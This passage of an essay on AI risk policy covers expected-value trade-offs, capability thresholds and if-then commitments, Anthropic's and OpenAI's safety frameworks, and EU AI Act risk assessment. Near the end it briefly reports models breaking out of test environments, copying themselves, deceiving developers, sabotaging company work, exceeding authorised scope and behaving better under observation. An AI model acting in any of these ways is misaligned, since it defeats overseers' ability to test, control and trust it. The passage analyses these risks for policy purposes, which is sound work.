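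They have a better answer, which is that people know much more about preventing cyberattacks. Suppose that for the same price the official can either halve the chance of the hospital attack or reduce the chance of extinction by a hundred-thousandth of its present value. The first option saves 500 lives in expectation. If p is the chance of extinction, the second saves

p × 8 billion ÷ 100,000 = 80,000p.

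The two are equal when p is about 0.6%. Protecting the hospitals should come first if p is 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate, but not if it is the median AI expert's 3%. So an official can take the risk of extinction fairly seriously and still spend the next dollar on an identified risk.

The calculation depends on the figure of one hundred-thousandth, which is invented. If research on extinction were ten times as effective, the break-even value would fall to about 0.06%, and the research would be the better choice under both forecasts. The argument for acting on identified risks is strong when a measure, such as better isolation for test agents, is cheap enough that nobody has to give up anything important for it. It is weaker when two expensive programmes compete for the same money.

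### Measures that may be too weak

If the danger is as large as Hubinger thinks, backups and better test environments may not be enough. A defence that works against today's agents may fail against next year's. Amodei came to a similar view about his own industry. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* quotes him as saying that fully addressing the risks requires "not just investing in risk prevention" but also slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, so that prevention has time to keep up.

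One reply is to prepare stronger measures without yet using them. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown now. They pointed out that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical means and institutions to slow down together.

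This request meets the second premise's standard, because ways of checking what happens in another country's data centres would cost little compared with a halt and would be useful to people with very different estimates of the danger. It also resembles the plans that robust decision making produces, which start with modest steps and add stronger ones if a warning appears. AI companies have written similar plans of their own, based on capability thresholds. All such plans fail if the warning comes too late. Someone who believes that the danger is already high will want the slowdown itself, and acting on identified risks cannot satisfy her, because she disagrees with others about the probability.

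Some who favour resilience may also object to the tools for slowing AI research, because a system that lets governments slow it everywhere could also let them decide who is allowed to do it. That danger also has a describable pathway, so it belongs on the same list of risks.

### Whether restrictions add to the danger

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions on AI could be harmful as well as expensive. In their essay on probabilities, they wrote that restricting AI would probably make extinction more likely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they make a conditional claim that drastic measures to control superintelligence will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The conditional claim is much easier to defend, but it offers no guidance to a government that doubts AI will be a normal technology.

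The unconditional version is a forecast about extinction, and it has no better basis than the p(doom) figures they reject. Leaving out a number doesn't change this, because "probably" is also an estimate.

They could instead defend the claim by describing how restrictions would do harm. If only a few companies are allowed to run the best AI systems, a single theft or bad decision at one of them could affect everybody, and hospitals and power companies could not use those systems to find weaknesses in their own networks. This is plausible, but it is also plausible that restrictions would keep dangerous systems away from attackers and give engineers more time to make them safe. Both effects may be real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

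The argument for acting on identified risks does not depend on the answer, because a government can require stronger isolation and pay for pandemic defences whether or not it also restricts AI. The answer matters when people who make this argument also use resilience as a reason to oppose restrictions. Researchers could gather some of the missing evidence from past releases by recording how soon criminals and network defenders each began to use a new model.

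## Capability thresholds and legal duties in AI practice

AI companies cannot reliably estimate how likely their next model is to cause a catastrophe, but they can test what it can do. Since 2023, the largest companies have therefore based their safety rules on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger agreed safeguards. To set a threshold, a company names a harm and works out which ability would let an AI system, or someone using it, cause that harm. It decides in advance which safeguards a model with that ability will require, then tests each new model for that ability.

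An if-then commitment has the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer agrees to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, helped to develop the idea in 2023 and explained it for newcomers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed commitments of this kind.

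People who disagree about probabilities can support the same commitment, because it requires strong safeguards only if tests find the dangerous ability. Someone who expects the ability next year will expect to need those safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect to need only the tests.

### One threshold, from test to safeguard

Karnofsky's main example is an AI model that acts as an expert adviser to a terrorist. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give this person a "substantial chance" of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

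In the ideal test, such people would try to make a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody could allow this. Researchers can instead give volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests in use when Karnofsky wrote were much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that cannot answer them is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making a weapon, so a bad score is reassuring. A good score is much weaker evidence that it could, because coaching someone through months of laboratory work is far harder than answering questions.

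Testers can also underestimate a model's abilities, because it may do better with different instructions or extra tools. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a margin by triggering the safeguards when a model seems close to the threshold.

Once a model reaches this threshold, the company may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. If the company cannot do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it.

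Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds of this kind. CB-1 concerns known weapons and applies to models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

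For models at CB-1, Anthropic promises to screen requests and answers with separate AI programs called classifiers, and to pay outsiders who find ways around them. It has also built an automated system to attack its own classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company compared this system with the outsiders who attacked its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and concluded that the system had met the goal of at least matching their combined results. The comparison shows which method found more weaknesses, but not how many both missed.

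### OpenAI's Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyber abilities, Reuters reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, still described the evidence as preliminary. After more tests, the company announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full cyber abilities.

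Nobody had to estimate the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack to make these decisions. But somebody must still judge whether the safeguards are worth the resources they use. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, so safeguards triggered by that rating would have come too late. OpenAI has since added protections that do not depend on the rating. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the test environment. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

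### The pledge to pause

Karnofsky's form of commitment includes a promise to delay a model when safeguards are not ready. Anthropic made such a promise in its first policy in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the company replaced that policy on 24 February 2026.

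Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the company that stopped will lose influence and the ability to study the best models. Anthropic therefore lists safeguards that the whole industry should adopt, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

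Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor who will soon have a comparable model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals, where the pressure to skip safeguards is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

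Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large profits and would have to be replaced by regulation. He also suggested that early commitments include an escape clause in case a less careful rival came close to building a better model. After the change, he noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which he wrote in a personal capacity, that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists two complaints from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation: this change, and the lack of any binding rule on internal use in the separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with the law.

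Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a pause by one company would make the world less safe, which nobody has measured. Every other company can use the same argument. Five developers could each say truthfully that stopping alone would change little, even if together they were creating a danger that none of them would defend. Anthropic does promise to report when it thinks the total risk is high. Its board and an independent trust must also approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on a comparison with its rivals.

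### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

Anthropic has another threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress would leave less time to prepare for every other danger. AI could meet this threshold by doubling the pace of progress Anthropic would expect without AI's help. In the policy's example, the normal pace is a ninefold gain in effective computing power each year, so double the pace would be an 81-fold (9²) gain a year.

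*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic came to declare this threshold met. In August the company reported an acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's example, that would mean a gain of 9^1.97, or about 76-fold, instead of the 81-fold gain at a factor of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

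On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this second statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

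The policy allows Anthropic to act on expectations. This is reasonable because tests show that progress has sped up only after the research that caused it is over, and Anthropic admits that it has missed such an acceleration before. But an expectation is a forecast, and a capability threshold was supposed to let people decide without agreeing on one. Outsiders also cannot check this forecast because Anthropic has kept some of the evidence confidential.

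The policy left Anthropic to decide how far to slow down. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that on 30 November the company adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Dario Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same announcement. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. A company can therefore slow down without a binding pledge, but the extent of the slowdown is then its own choice.

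### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale threats to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that arise from the models' high capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

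The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Providers that sign it must examine at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They estimate the probability and severity of each, either in numbers, such as a percentage range and an amount in euros, or in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact". The survey of NATO officers showed that two readers may take "unlikely" to mean very different probabilities.

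The Code requires the provider to define tiers for each of the four dangers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, but sets no maximum probability. At least one tier must be one that the provider's model has not reached. The provider must explain why the risk at a given tier is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. European regulators have adopted capability thresholds and left each company to propose its own. Regulators can challenge a company's reasoning, but Jackson and colleagues found that there is no agreed method to check it against.

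### How the choice of bound changes the result

Other parts of the Act cover AI systems built for particular uses, such as ranking job applicants. A provider whose system falls into a listed high-risk area can avoid that area's duties by judging that the system poses no significant risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows how much this judgement depends on the meaning of "probability", "severity" and "combination".

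A probability depends on which event the provider counts. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in a million conversations. The probability per conversation is 0.0001%, but if people hold ten million conversations a year, the chance of at least one dangerous answer that year is over 99.99%.

It also depends on how the provider treats missing evidence. If testers see no dangerous answers in 1,000 conversations, the observed rate is zero. But with a true rate of 0.3%, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none, so a cautious regulator could use 0.3% as an upper bound. For ten million conversations, this would raise the estimate from zero dangerous answers to 30,000.

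The figure a company has to report affects its incentive to test. With only 100 test conversations and no dangerous answers, the observed frequency is still zero, but the upper bound rises to about 3%. A company that may report the frequency gains nothing by testing more, since any dangerous answer it found would raise the figure, while a company that must report the upper bound can lower it by testing more. Gasiola and colleagues call choosing a convenient interpretation "risk hacking" and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

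Severity is harder to quantify. A European court awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the European Commission had transferred unlawfully, but nobody has an equivalent figure for damage to democracy. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, as judges do when they decide that one right outweighs another.

Regulators must combine probability and severity. Suppose system A has a one-in-a-million chance of doing €1 billion of damage, and system B has an even chance of doing €10,000 of damage. The expected losses are €1,000 and €5,000, so a regulator who sets the threshold at an expected loss of €3,000 would regulate only B. Another regulator might first select the systems that could do more than €1 million of damage and only then ask how likely the damage is, which would mean examining A and ignoring B.

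Gasiola and colleagues think the Act follows the severity-first approach. For example, it bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, regardless of how often that would cause harm. Like minimax loss, this approach starts from how bad the outcome could be, but it lets a regulator relax the rules afterwards if she finds that outcome very unlikely.

### Numbers inside the thresholds

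In a footnote, Karnofsky suggests reading "substantial chance" as "greater than 10 percent". That number reflects a judgement about how much danger is tolerable, and it means little without an estimate of how many people will try.

Suppose one person every ten years tries to make a catastrophic weapon with a model exactly at this threshold. The chance of a successful attack is about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% a year. If a government will tolerate a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, the safeguards have to stop 99 of every 100 attempts. If ten people try every year, they have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000. Karnofsky asks that a determined user "reliably fail", which could describe either standard.

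In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose stating openly how much risk is tolerable. A risk threshold might limit how much a model may increase the chance that cybercriminals do a given amount of damage. Aviation regulators already set one, requiring that a failure that would destroy an airliner be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and her colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to assess reliably. They therefore recommend that companies first set a risk threshold, use it to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those when making decisions. They add that regulators have more right than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

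This division of labour is sensible because it would make a company write down how many attackers it expects, so that others could dispute the figure. Risk models like the one Murray and colleagues built for ransomware could supply some of the missing steps in the calculation, but the resulting capability threshold would be no more reliable than the estimates behind it. Some people want to avoid the calculation by banning certain abilities outright. Jackson and colleagues compare these "red lines" to the treaties against chemical weapons and landmines.

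Decisions based on capability thresholds therefore still depend on numbers, but several narrower estimates replace the single estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Researchers can measure some of these, such as how often novices in a laboratory study succeed with a model's help, but no study can show how many people will attempt an attack in 2028.

A risk threshold also takes into account that developers can change the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on how people build and govern the systems, and rejects the picture of it as a throw of dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". A company can meet a risk threshold by improving its safeguards, but it cannot work out from a p(doom) what to improve.

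### Outgrown tests and missing thresholds

Easy tests are useful only while models fail them. Once a model passes, the company needs a harder test or has to rely on judgement. After testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was getting harder to rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It added a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work.

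Companies can also move a threshold as their models approach it. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the level it had chosen was dangerous enough to require them. In May 2025, eight days before first applying its stronger security standard to a model, it decided the standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from theft by a few employees.

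*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a check on changes to capability thresholds. It suggests that people writing commitments in 2020 would have promised to pause if an AI deceived its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done or nearly done what was on the post's list, and it concludes that companies should pause. That does not necessarily follow, because people in 2020 might have set the threshold in the wrong place. But a company that changes a threshold should explain what it has learned since setting it, so that others can tell whether the change is a correction or an excuse.

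On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would stay useful for longer as models improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a series of industry-wide thresholds. Developers would show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

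InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports several drawbacks of perplexity scores. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare across companies and that perplexity does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also has no direct link to a particular harm. Two models with the same score might contain very different amounts of information about viruses, so OpenAI would need other tests to decide which safeguards each model requires.

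Some dangers have no suitable threshold. Karnofsky excludes harms that build up from many small incidents, which he thinks people may have to notice and correct as they go. He also warns that the most important risk may be one that nobody has thought of, though strong security for model weights would help against many dangers.

A company also cannot use a capability threshold to detect a model that misuses a permitted ability. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026, and Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was reacting to how the model used its abilities, and companies need to test behaviour as well as skill to find such problems. However, a model that recognises a behavioural test may behave better during it than afterwards.
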